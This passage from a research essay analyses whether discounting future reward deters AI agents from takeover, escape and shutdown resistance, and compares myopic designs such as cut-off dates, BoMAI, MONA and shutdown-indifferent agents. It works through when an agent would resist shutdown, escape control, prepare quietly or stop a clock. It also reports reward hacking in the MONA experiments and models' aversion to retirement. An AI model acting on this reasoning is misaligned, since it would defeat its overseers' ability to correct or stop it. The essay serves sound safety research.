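When c = 1, this is the original threshold. For a guaranteed payoff of R = 10 after a year, the threshold rises from 2.3 to 6.8 if the agent gives up 1% of its reward, and to 16 if it gives up a millionth. If it gives up nothing, no finite rate deters it. For example, an agent might come across an administrator's password during its normal work and save it in case it proves useful. Because the agent gives up no reward by saving the password, doing so is worthwhile however little weight it gives to next year.

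Some power is useful immediately, such as extra computing power that speeds up the job the agent is already doing. The theorem by Turner and colleagues that holds at every γ also concerns power that takes no extra time to gain.

Power that grows creates a different problem. Suppose an agent's resources grow at rate g while it reinvests them, and it gets no reward until it spends them. If it waits until time t, a unit of resources becomes e^(gt) units, each with a weight of e^(−λt). The present value is

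e^(gt) × e^(−λt) = e^((g−λ)t).

This rises with t whenever g is larger than λ, so the agent keeps reinvesting for as long as the growth lasts. The original formula gives the same result, because R is now e^(gT) and so ln(R)/T is g. Making the plan longer therefore doesn't make it less attractive.

If the agent's resources double every month, g is 8.3 a year, and the agent would spend them now only if its effective horizon were shorter than 44 days. If they grow by 20% a year, it would spend them now at any λ above 0.18 a year. These thresholds apply only if the agent has to choose between growth and reward. If it can use the same resources for both with little loss of either, as a factory might make both paperclips and parts for new machines, it has no reason to stop growing, whatever its discount rate.

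The faster an agent can take over, the smaller T is and the higher the rate must be. If a more capable agent can finish the half-year takeover in a week, the threshold for a payoff of 10³⁰ rises from 138 to about 3,600 a year, an effective horizon of 2.4 hours. If the takeover needs only a day, the horizon falls to 21 minutes. For R = 10, a one-week plan requires a rate of 120 a year, about 50 times the rate for a one-year plan.

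Designers could discount by the agent's own steps instead of by calendar time. An agent that worked ten times faster would then have a tenth of the horizon in calendar time, but could still plan the same amount of work. This wouldn't help against an agent that learned to reach the same result in fewer steps, or that could divide the work among many copies.

Discounting by steps also conflicts with the claim that the discount is correct, because nullifying events happen in calendar time. A faster agent faces a lower true hazard per step, so a correct discount would let it make longer plans as it became more capable.

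### Reducing the payoff with risk aversion

Since R matters so much, designers might do better to change what the agent values. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to be risk-averse in resources, meaning that each extra dollar or unit of computing power is worth less to them than the last. Its main example is the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Utility can never reach 1, even if the AI owns the universe.

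Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and that there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars for cooperating. Rebellion is worth at most 0.5. Cooperation is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x is about $394. An AI that valued every dollar equally would want more than half the universe in return for cooperating.

Risk aversion also greatly lowers the discount rate needed for deterrence. An AI that is certain to receive $394 for cooperating has a utility of 0.98, so R is at most 1.02. Discounting utility at about 0.04 a year would be enough to deter a half-year takeover, even one that was sure to succeed, whereas the paperclip AI would require a rate of 138. Average retirement rates are at least ten times as high as 0.04.

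But the answer depends on whether the AI discounts utility or money. Forethought counts future pay as part of the AI's wealth and discounts it before calculating utility. At 10% a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day has a present value of $394. If the AI discounted money at a rate of 50 a year, the wage would have to be about $54 a day to have the same present value. But 10³⁰ dollars half a year away would still have a present value of more than 10¹⁹ dollars, which gives a utility of almost exactly 1. Raising the discount rate on money would therefore increase the wage needed for cooperation long before it made takeover less attractive to the AI.

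Forethought's proposal depends on the AI being more confident of payment than of a successful rebellion. An extremely powerful AI might be almost certain it would win, in which case no payment would be enough. The proposal also depends on how risk-averse the AI is. An AI that is too risk-averse would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. One that is 10,000 times less risk-averse than the main example would want about $3.94 million, although Forethought thinks paying a very capable AI that much could still be affordable.

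Developers can only train risk aversion on small gambles and must hope that it carries over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Before training, the model chose a safe option called "Cooperate" 2% of the time when the stakes were astronomically high. After training to be cautious at low stakes, it chose that option between 39% and about 70% of the time, depending on the method. They concluded that the effect was not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe.

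## Would such an agent accept being shut down?

An agent that expects people to stop it can plan less far ahead, or it can make itself harder to stop. The break-even rates for a takeover were calculated mostly as if the hazard were outside the agent's control. If the agent can lower its hazard, a discount rate that follows the true hazard gives it a reason to do so.

### What a lower hazard is worth

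Suppose an agent earns a reward of r per day for as long as it runs, and its model of the world contains a constant hazard λ of shutdown per day. Its future is worth

∫₀^∞ r·e^(−λt) dt = r/λ.

With r = 1 and λ = 0.01, the agent's expected future reward, r/λ, is 100. If the agent can cut λ to 0.001, perhaps by copying itself to a server that nobody checks, its expected future reward rises to 1,000, so it would give up as much as 900 units of reward to make the cut. If the work instead took T days and earned nothing, the agent would survive to finish it with probability e^(−0.01T). The work would be worth doing if 1,000 × e^(−0.01T) is more than 100, so the agent would go without reward for up to 230 days.

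The same reduction in the hazard rate λ is worth more to an agent that is already fairly safe. Lowering λ from 0.01 to 0.009 adds 11 to the value of its future, while lowering it from 0.002 to 0.001 adds 500.

If the designers add a fixed discount rate ρ of 0.1 a day, the agent's future is worth r/(ρ + λ), which is 9.1 with a hazard of 0.01 and 10 with no hazard. Removing the hazard gains only about 0.9, and the agent would go without reward for at most 21 hours to do so.

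| Fixed rate ρ (per day) | Value of the future if λ = 0.01 | Value if λ = 0 | Gain from removing the hazard | Longest time without reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Infinite | Infinite | No limit |
| 0.001 | 91 | 1,000 | 909 | 218 days |
| 0.01 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 35 days |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 10 | 0.9 | 21 hours |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 | 14 minutes |

An agent that models its actual hazard has a stronger reason to resist shutdown than one that discounts at a fixed rate. If their total discount rates are the same, the two make the same choices until they can affect their hazard, for example by disabling an off switch. The claim that hazard-rate discounting is correct supports modelling the hazard, but the claim that it is safe supports the fixed rate, which is pure time preference.

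Designers might try to get both by setting ρ equal to the true hazard and leaving shutdown out of the agent's model. The agent would then value its future at r/ρ whatever happened to the off switch, so it would have no reason to tamper with the switch. But a capable agent would probably discover that people can stop it. It would then count the hazard twice, once in ρ and once in its model, and have a reason to reduce that hazard.

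A fixed discount rate helps less when shutdown is imminent. A hazard of 0.01 a day is a remote risk, but an agent that learns its operators will switch it off tonight would lose all its future reward. Suppose it can prevent this by spending its last h hours resisting, and that nobody will try again. With ρ now measured per hour, working normally until the end is worth r(1 − e^(−ρh))/ρ, and resisting is worth re^(−ρh)/ρ. The agent accepts shutdown only if e^(−ρh) is below 1/2, so its discounting half-life must be shorter than the time it takes to resist.

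These sums assume that the agent must be running to collect its reward. An agent loses less from being shut down if it values effects of its actions that continue afterward.

### Shutdown as zero reward

The formula r/λ counts no reward after the agent stops. This matches Theorem 5 of Martin and colleagues, which shows that AIXI values death as it would a permanent state with zero reward. Two more of their theorems give the consequences for AIμ, a version of AIXI that already knows its true environment. Both assume that at least one of the agent's actions has nonzero value.

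Theorem 7 shows that if an agent's rewards are bounded and never negative, and some action has a non-zero value, the agent will not take an action that is certain to kill it at once. Death is worth 0, and since rewards are never negative, any non-zero value must be higher.

Theorem 8 covers rewards that are bounded and always negative. If any available action leads to certain immediate death, the agent takes such an action, because death is worth 0 and every other option is worth less.

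Subtracting a constant from every reward can therefore turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one. In an environment without death, the subtraction lowers the value of every policy by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. With a hazard, subtracting 1 a day lowers a policy's value by 1/λ, so the policies that keep the agent alive longest lose the most. An agent with r = −1 values its future at −100 if λ is 0.01 and at −1,000 if λ is 0.001. It would accept a loss of up to 900 to stop anyone from lowering λ from 0.01 to 0.001.

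Neither proof depends on how steeply the agent discounts. In these cases, a high discount rate reduces how much the agent would give up to get the outcome it prefers, but doesn't change which outcome that is.

Many practical reward schemes mix gains and losses, and neither theorem covers them. For example, an agent might lose 1 for each day a task remains unfinished and gain 50 on completing it. Ignoring discounting, it would prefer to keep running if it expects to finish within 50 days and to stop if it expects to take longer, so it might resist shutdown on a short project and welcome it on a long one.

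Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a tripwire. An agent with such rewards would destroy itself as soon as it was competent enough, before it could improve itself to a dangerous level. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a risk and that giving it a safe way to stop would be hard. For instance, the quickest way for the agent to get people to switch it off might be to do something alarming.

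### What a patient agent would pay

The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proves three theorems about agents with such a button. The third concerns what an agent gives up to influence shutdown, which in most cases includes at least some time.

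His earlier theorems explain why an agent would care about the button. Suppose an agent can discover zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long run. If the agent prefers more facts to fewer among runs of the same length, and its preferences are complete and consistent, it can be indifferent in at most six of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one length to the other, so it would gain from influencing the button. It will try to do so if it loses nothing by trying and meets some further conditions.

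The Third Theorem allows for a cost. It has these conditions:

- **Option Set Independence:** the agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
- **Pareto Indifference:** the agent is indifferent between histories that have the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown.
- **Completeness:** for any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
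- **Transitivity:** if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- **Patience:** in the case at hand, the agent would give up e units of utility at one step to gain ke units at a later step, and it would refuse to gain e at the earlier step if that meant losing le later.

An agent that maximises expected discounted reward ranks every prospect by a single number, so it meets the first four conditions if reward is the utility in question. It also meets Patience in some cases at any discount factor γ above zero. If the later step is d steps away, k and l only have to exceed 1/γ^d. At γ = 0.5, the agent gives up a reward of 1 now for any reward above 2 at the next step.

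The proof compares two histories. In one, the agent earns i now and j later. In the other, it earns i now, but people shut it down before it can earn j.

1. Suppose the agent prefers to keep running. By Patience, it would like even better to give up e now and gain ke later. By Transitivity, it prefers that trade to being shut down, so it is willing to lose e now in order to avoid shutdown.
2. Suppose it prefers shutdown. By Patience, it prefers its ordinary future to one with e more now and le less later. It therefore prefers shutdown to that future too, and is willing to forgo e to bring shutdown about.
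3. If it is indifferent, both conclusions follow.

Completeness rules out any other possibilities. The more patient the agent is, the smaller k and l can be, so it is willing to sacrifice more now for a given later gain or loss.

Thornley illustrates this with an agent that can either discover 50 facts at the first step and then be shut down, or spend the first step preventing the shutdown and discover 101 facts at the second. He thinks that to be even minimally useful, an agent should prefer 101 facts at the next step to 50 now. If the agent also treats being shut down as no worse than running for a step and finding nothing, it gives up the 50 facts and prevents the shutdown.

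For a discounting agent, this happens whenever 101γ is greater than 50, or γ is above 0.495. If each step lasts a day, that includes every discount rate below 0.70 a day, which means every effective horizon longer than about a day and a half. At ρ = 0.1 a day, the agent would forgo as many as 91 facts. Even an extremely impatient agent, with γ = 0.1, would forgo 10.

The general theorem is weaker than this example. It shows that the agent would make a sacrifice for a future in which it keeps running and also receives the extra ke, but not that it would do so for survival alone. In the example, survival alone is enough because shutdown is worth zero. The theorem also doesn't establish how often an agent will meet an opportunity that requires a small enough sacrifice to take. For example, an agent willing to give up at most 91 facts won't interfere with a button if reaching it means giving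 up 200.

Thornley calls training impatient agents with a time-discounted reward "promising", but he thinks every degree of impatience sacrifices either usefulness or safety. An agent with no patience would seem to us to be flailing wildly, because it would care only about the current step, which lasts only as long as one action. A slightly patient agent would be slightly useful, but it would sometimes give up reward to influence the shutdown button. More patience would make it both more useful and more willing to do so. Designers would have to ensure that interfering with the button always requires giving up more reward than the agent is willing to lose. That is likely to get harder as agents become more capable, since they can find ways to interfere that require giving up less.

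Training the agent to dislike interfering doesn't fully solve this. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods that its trainers penalised, such as blocking someone's path to the button, and then discover that it could talk the person out of pressing it. Its dislike might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually large opportunity. A patient agent would accept costs to find a method that its training had missed, so impatience could still be useful as a supplement. (Thornley's own remedy is to give up Completeness.)

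### Longer tasks require more patience

Developers want agents that can finish longer tasks, which gives them a reason to avoid high discount rates. The horizon of about a working week that Faisal reported for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Forecasters had expected slower progress. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year and only a 20% chance that the horizon would exceed about 40 hours.

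The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's figures to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

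Everyday work also seems to be harder for agents than benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the horizon in data on OpenAI's internal use of AI, and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

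Poor judgement would explain many of these shortfalls as well as impatience would, so they don't show that current agents need more patience. METR's hours are also hours of human work, whereas a discount rate applies to calendar time. If an agent does a person's week of work in four hours and receives its reward on completion, the reward keeps 98% of its weight even at ρ = 0.1 a day. A very impatient agent could therefore do a lot of today's work.

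The agent would do badly at work whose value takes months to appear. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of a task where success is slow to confirm. At the same rate, a reward that arrives after 90 days has about 0.01% of its weight, so the agent would choose whichever direction produced results this week.

Suppose the calendar time that tasks take grows as fast as METR's horizons, about tenfold a year. Within a year, designers then have to cut ρ from 0.1 to 0.01 a day to give a reward at the end of a task the same weight as before. With a shutdown hazard of 0.01, the gain from removing the hazard rises from 0.9 to 50. In general this gain is

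rλ/(ρ(ρ + λ)),

which is close to rλ/ρ² when ρ is much larger than λ. Making the horizon ten times as long can therefore make an agent willing to pay almost a hundred times as much to protect itself. The increase is smaller if agents also become faster, since their tasks then take less calendar time.

### Less to lose

An impatient agent will give up less to survive, and for the same reason it will accept a higher risk of being shut down. Suppose an action gains the agent g but adds a probability q of immediate shutdown. If the agent's future is worth V to it, it takes the action when g is greater than qV. An agent with a future worth 100 needs a gain of more than 5 to accept an extra 5% chance of shutdown. With ρ = 0.1, its future is worth 9.1 and the threshold falls to 0.45. The threat of shutdown is therefore a much weaker deterrent against misbehavior when the agent is impatient.

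*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar effect in agents that can run out of resources. Each agent has a budget that rises and falls with its rewards, and it stops for good when the budget reaches zero. The agents don't discount future rewards, but having a limited number of rounds left has some of the same effects as a short effective horizon.

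In the main example, an AI assistant answers a user whose accumulated satisfaction is the budget. The user leaves when the budget runs out. Each answer leaves the user satisfied (+10), neutral (+1), dissatisfied (−20) or very dissatisfied (−100).

| Action | Possible results | Expected reward | Expected reward to the agent with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Always neutral | 1 | 1 |
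| Give a moderate answer | 90% satisfied, 10% dissatisfied | 7 | 8 |
| Give an extreme answer | 95% satisfied, 5% very dissatisfied | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user. But an agent with a budget of 10 can lose no more than 10, so a loss of 100 is no worse for it than a loss of 20, and in the last round it gives the extreme answer. When its budget is low but many rounds remain, it asks for more detail instead, because the extreme answer would put all those future rewards at risk. The switch comes somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds from the end. With a large enough budget, the agent gives the moderate answer.

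Raising the penalty for the extreme answer from 100 to 1,000 would make no difference, since the agent would still lose only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that designers can instead reward a safe alternative, as long as the safe and harmful actions share no possible results. In this example, a large enough bonus for a neutral result works.

They also tried a gambling game on five language models. A player starts with $1 and in each round chooses between a certain gain of $1 and a coin flip that wins or loses $10. A player who reaches zero is out. With three rounds, the expected final wealth is $6.88 after opening with the coin flip and $6.50 after opening with the safe dollar. Three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, chose the flip when told to think for as long as they needed, and the safe dollar when told to think briefly. Two models without extended reasoning took the safe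 dollar. With ten rounds, all five models took the safe dollar. The researchers present this as an illustration, with too few trials for statistics, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used. The results suggest that an agent has to reason fairly well to notice that it has little to lose.

### Would early replacement make an agent act at once?

An agent that expects its owner to replace it soon might try to seize control immediately, because it won't get a better chance. A high hazard rate might therefore encourage the ambitious plans it was hoped to prevent. Few studies seem to have examined this worry directly, but the same arithmetic can show when it applies.

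Suppose an agent can make one quick attempt to escape human control. It succeeds with probability p, which removes the hazard λ and leaves its daily reward unchanged. If it fails, people shut it down. The attempt is worth pr/ρ and carrying on as normal is worth r/(ρ + λ), so the agent makes the attempt if

p > ρ/(ρ + λ).

| Fixed rate ρ (per day) | Replacement after 1,000 days on average | Replacement after 100 days | Replacement after 10 days |
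|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

Faster replacement lowers the chance of success an agent needs before it will try to escape, because it makes carrying on less valuable but doesn't change the value of having escaped. If escaping removed the hazard completely, an agent with no fixed discount rate would try at any chance above zero. If escaping only cut the hazard from 0.01 to 0.001, the agent would need a chance above 10%.

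A high fixed rate raises the required chance because it reduces the value of both options. In this model, the worry therefore applies far more to the modelled hazard than to a fixed rate. The protection weakens if escaping would also bring in more reward. An agent that expected ten times its usual daily reward after escaping would require only a tenth of the chance in the table, which is 5% with ρ = 0.1 and replacement after ten days on average.

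An agent also has to choose when to try to resist shutdown. Suppose its chance of success is 5% today and would be 50% after a year of preparation. If it has no fixed discount rate and success would be worth the same at either time, it waits as long as 0.5 × e^(−λ) is greater than 0.05, which means a hazard rate λ below 2.3 a year. AI models that last between one and two and a half years have average hazard rates well below this, so such an agent would prepare quietly. If companies replaced their agents every three months on average, it would do better to try now or not at all.

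That could be an advantage for safety. An attempt with a 5% chance of success will probably fail, and people would learn from the failure that the agent was dangerous while it was still weak. A patient agent might show no sign of trouble until it was likely to win. But a company that runs thousands of agents would face many such attempts. If each had an independent 5% chance, at least one of the first 14 would probably succeed. Failed attempts could also do serious damage, and an agent with little to lose would have little reason to avoid causing it.

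An agent has more reason to act early if its retirement date is announced than if it is replaced at random. Under a constant hazard, its expected future is always the same. But as a known date approaches, an agent that earns reward only while running has less and less to lose by being caught.

The argument assumes that the agent minds being replaced. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, written on behalf of the research lab Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) presents evidence that many older Claude models are strongly averse to their retirement and that newer ones are much less so. If the newer models' answers reflect what they would do, they have less reason to act early. Starlight, however, suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer in ways that harm them. Either way, it is unclear how a model would behave if it had a real opportunity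 to prevent its retirement, since a model can express a strong aversion in conversation and still do nothing about it.

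## How does it compare with proposals for myopic agents?

Exponential discounting never reduces a reward's weight to zero. At a rate of 50 a year, a reward half a year away keeps about one 70-billionth of its weight, so an agent would still give up a reward of 1 now for a reward of 100 billion then. Several other proposals for limiting AI agents don't discount gradually. They treat very large distant payoffs differently and reduce the agent's abilities in different ways.

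| Rule | Very large payoff in the far future | What sets the limit | What the agent does worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting at the hazard rate | Can still outweigh everything else | The chance that an action stops mattering | Slow work, if the rate is high |
| Cut-off date | Counts for nothing after the date | The designers' choice | Anything that pays off after the date |
| Confinement to an episode | Counts for nothing after the episode | A sealed room | Tasks that need results from outside |
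| Single steps plus an overseer's approval | Counts only if the overseer foresees it and approves | What the overseer can judge | Good plans that the overseer can't follow |
| Indifference to the length of a run | Keeps its full value | No limit on planning, only on paying to affect shutdown | Work that depends on staying in operation |

### A date after which nothing counts

*Can time preferences make AI safe?* describes an AI whose utility drops to zero on a set date. The AI has no reason to pursue a deceptive plan whose rewards come after that date, however large they are. It might even tell people about the plan if doing so earned it some utility before the date.

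Before the date, every reward counts in full. Suppose one agent has 30 days left until its cut-off, and another discounts with an effective horizon of 30 days. Both earn 1 a day from ordinary work. A takeover that is sure to succeed would earn nothing for d days and R a day after that. The agent with the cut-off prefers the takeover if R(30 − d) is greater than 30, or

d < 30(1 − 1/R).

By the earlier threshold formula, the discounting agent prefers it if d < 30 ln R.

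| Daily reward after the takeover | Longest worthwhile takeover with a cut-off in 30 days | Longest worthwhile takeover with a 30-day effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 days | 21 days |
| 10 | 27 days | 69 days |
| 1,000,000 | Just under 30 days | 1.1 years |
| 10³⁰ | Just under 30 days | 5.7 years |

A myopic agent with a fixed 30-day limit ignores later payoffs, however large, whereas under hazard-rate discounting a large enough payoff can lead an agent to plan any distance ahead. Neither rule prevents a takeover that takes a week.

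As with discounting, designers would have to cap the agent's utility. Otherwise a six-month plan with a valuable enough outcome would be worth trying for the tiny chance of finishing it within the 30 days.

An agent that cares only about rewards before a fixed date has less and less to lose as the date approaches, as with an announced retirement, and afterwards it has no reason to prefer any action to any other. Designers could instead use a moving window, so that the agent always cares only about the next 30 days. Its preferences would then change from day to day, since a reward 31 days away is worth nothing today and its full value tomorrow. Such an agent wouldn't start a 40-day takeover, but if its ordinary work happened to complete the first two weeks of one, it might carry out the rest.

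The agent also needs to know the time. The post suggests giving it a clock that runs on an unalterable physical process, such as radioactive decay. But if the agent's utility depends on the clock's reading, the agent would gain by stopping the clock, because the cut-off would never come.

Designers would impose a cut-off for safety, without claiming that it is correct. The water company's agent would place no value on a new pipe that took six weeks to install, even if the pipe would then last a century, and designers would have to accept that loss.

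### Confining the agent to an episode

A fast enough agent can finish its plan before any deadline. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) try to prevent this in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* by sealing the agent's computer in a room with a human operator. Their theoretical agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), prints text on a screen, and the operator types in replies and rewards between 0 and 1. BoMAI maximises its total reward for the current episode, without discounting. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining rewards are zero.

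BoMAI therefore can't affect the outside world until its rewards for the episode are final. Taking over the world would add nothing to those rewards, even if it could do so in a second. No discount rate offers this protection, because a faster agent can always get a reward sooner.

However, BoMAI has to learn how its rewards work, and it could wrongly conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, which someone might alter after leaving the room. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this theory fits the evidence as well as the true one. It would also give BoMAI a reason to trick the operator into tampering.

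Cohen and colleagues address this by making BoMAI favour world models that need little memory during an episode. A model that uses ℓ memory cells gets a prior weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, ten extra cells reduce a model's weight by a factor of 1,024. A model in which the outside world affects the current rewards has to track that world during the episode, which should take more memory than treating it as frozen until the door opens.

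As β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless models provably approaches 1. The proof assumes that a harmful model needs more memory than the true model if the two are equally accurate. The evidence given for this assumption is indirect. Among the better agents on a public leaderboard, memory use rose with the size of the environment. The theorem also guarantees nothing about early episodes.

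In another theorem, BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in occasional exploratory episodes. To do this, it must compare an enormous number of possible worlds, including the real one, so nobody could run it. Even a practical version would be seriously limited, because the operator has to judge each answer before leaving the room. If it proposed a new cancer treatment, its reward would depend on how convincing the proposal sounded, since results from patients would come too late. Cohen and colleagues suggest that operators could use later episodes to ask for the best arguments against earlier proposals.

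Episode length matters a great deal for agents outside a sealed room. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the period over which training pushes a model to optimise from what engineers call an episode, which may be shorter. He also notes that a model with no goals beyond the episode may still seek power during it. An agent with internet access and month-long episodes would be in much the same position as the agent with a 30-day cut-off.

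### Agents that weigh only the current step

*Open Problems with Myopia* calls the extreme case, γ = 0, time-limited myopia. Such an agent can still carry out long plans if its goal at each step is to do what a human would do. The human plans ahead, and the agent copies the resulting action without giving weight to its later effects. For example, it wouldn't give someone a simple plan today just to make that person easier to imitate tomorrow.

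An imitator is only as capable as the person it copies, and its mistakes could be harmful. An imitator that saw a person buying paperclips might infer that people want paperclips and try to turn the universe into them.

The post tests myopia with an imaginary button that gives the agent a reward of 1 now and takes away 10 in the next episode. A fully myopic agent presses it, but a discounting agent does so only if it values reward in the next episode less than a tenth as much as reward now. Refusing to press stands for deception, in which an agent gives up reward during training to get more later.

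Even a fully myopic agent might refuse to press the button. If it expects its earlier selves to have reasoned exactly as it does, it may take its own refusal as a sign that they refused too, which would spare it the loss of 10. It may also be unsure which step it is on. Suppose pressing the button takes 10 from the reward of every version of the agent after step 1,000. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past that step will refuse for the sake of its current reward. Similarly, an agent that can't tell training from deployment might deceive people without caring about the future at all.

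A high discount rate wouldn't prevent this either, because the refusals come from the agent's beliefs about its situation, not from patience. The post proposes a deliberately "dumb" decision theory that ignores such reasoning. A commenter thought that ensuring an agent used it would be about as hard as aligning the agent. The post notes that any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, so knowing that an agent is myopic is never enough to show that it is safe.

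### Letting an overseer look ahead

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to keep the one-step limit without restricting the agent to imitation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, add an overseer's opinion to the reward for each step. (The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.) In state s, the agent takes the action a that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

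where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer can be a person or a model and can look years ahead, but has to judge the action by its predicted effects and not its actual ones.

Under MONA, an overseer at the water company could approve a pipe that will last a century, and the agent would install it to get today's approval. A discount rate high enough to deter a slow takeover would also make the agent neglect the pipe. MONA can treat the pipe and the takeover differently because it doesn't rely on delay to distinguish them.

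It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through a series of steps that its designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both.

In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for correct tests and for code that passed them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass them. Its measured reward was higher than under MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests.

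In the second, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing identical finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. Under MONA, it scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but under ordinary training it still used hints. They suspect it already had a strong tendency not to mention nationality.

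The third setting was a small grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent can score twice by blocking the camera. With accurate approval and a one-step horizon, the agent did what its designers intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the approval was less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with very noisy approval, the researchers found a horizon at which it did well without cheating.

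Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reexamined the released data for this task. An ordinary neural-network agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while a MONA agent never did. Heath then replaced the perfect approval signal with classifiers trained to predict good and bad behaviour. The best agent never cheated either, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, while the original runs lasted about a million. We can't yet tell from this result whether learned approval is safe, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat.

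Designers can also let a MONA agent optimise over several steps and rely on approval for anything later. Farquhar and colleagues contrast this with discounting, because the multi-step agent keeps a high weight on nearby rewards and puts no direct weight on rewards past the horizon. Those later rewards may still influence the agent indirectly, because its later choices will take them into account.

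MONA makes agents less capable, since they won't learn good strategies that their overseer can't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, where they think monitoring is enough.

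MONA also doesn't prevent harm that takes a single step, and the agent still has a reason to mislead its overseer about its current action. Designers would have to keep each step too small for the agent to do anything very dangerous. That gets harder as agents become more capable, as does finding a discount rate that deters takeover, because more capable agents could take over faster.

### Can the overseer see far enough?

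Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued against myopic training in 2020, several years before MONA, because he worried that it would make agents less capable. If an agent sends an email, someone training it myopically has to decide immediately whether sending it was a good idea. In ordinary training, they can wait for the reply and reward the agent then, and the algorithm will credit the earlier actions that led to the reply. Defenders of myopic training answered that someone has to predict long-term effects anyway, because nobody can wait 100 years to give feedback on one action. They hoped that an overseer with help from AI could predict these effects better than the agent.

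Ngo also doubted that approval was safer than reward. If an overseer approves of whatever seems likely to produce more berries, the agent can learn the same power-seeking as it would from a reward for berries. One defender replied that an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world would disapprove, so small errors in approval probably wouldn't encourage a catastrophe the way small errors in a reward function can. Another defender thought a dangerous plan was unlikely because it would need many separate approvals that happened to fit together. Ngo answered that the approvals wouldn't be separate, because the overseer would judge every action by where it seemed to lead.

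The defenders also suggested that the overseer could watch a whole series of actions before rating each one. Ngo objected that the agent could then use the series to deceive the overseer about the final result, and the overseer would approve every step.

An experiment with MONA supports Ngo. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decisions a frozen model made from the agent's summaries. The agent began hinting at nationality again, even though it was still optimising only one step. MONA's safety therefore depends on withholding from the overseer information that would make its approval more accurate.

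Imitation avoids this problem, because the training compares the agent's action with the human's and nobody rates the action's effects. But one of its supporters thought that pure imitation probably wouldn't produce a capable enough agent. Ngo and his critics agreed that myopic training doesn't guarantee an agent that thinks myopically, which is also a problem for trained discount rates.

### Removing the preference about shutdown

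An agent can accept being shut down without being short-sighted. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is the whole sequence of situations and actions up to the agent's shutdown. The agent might prefer a trajectory that earns its user more money to another of the same length, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

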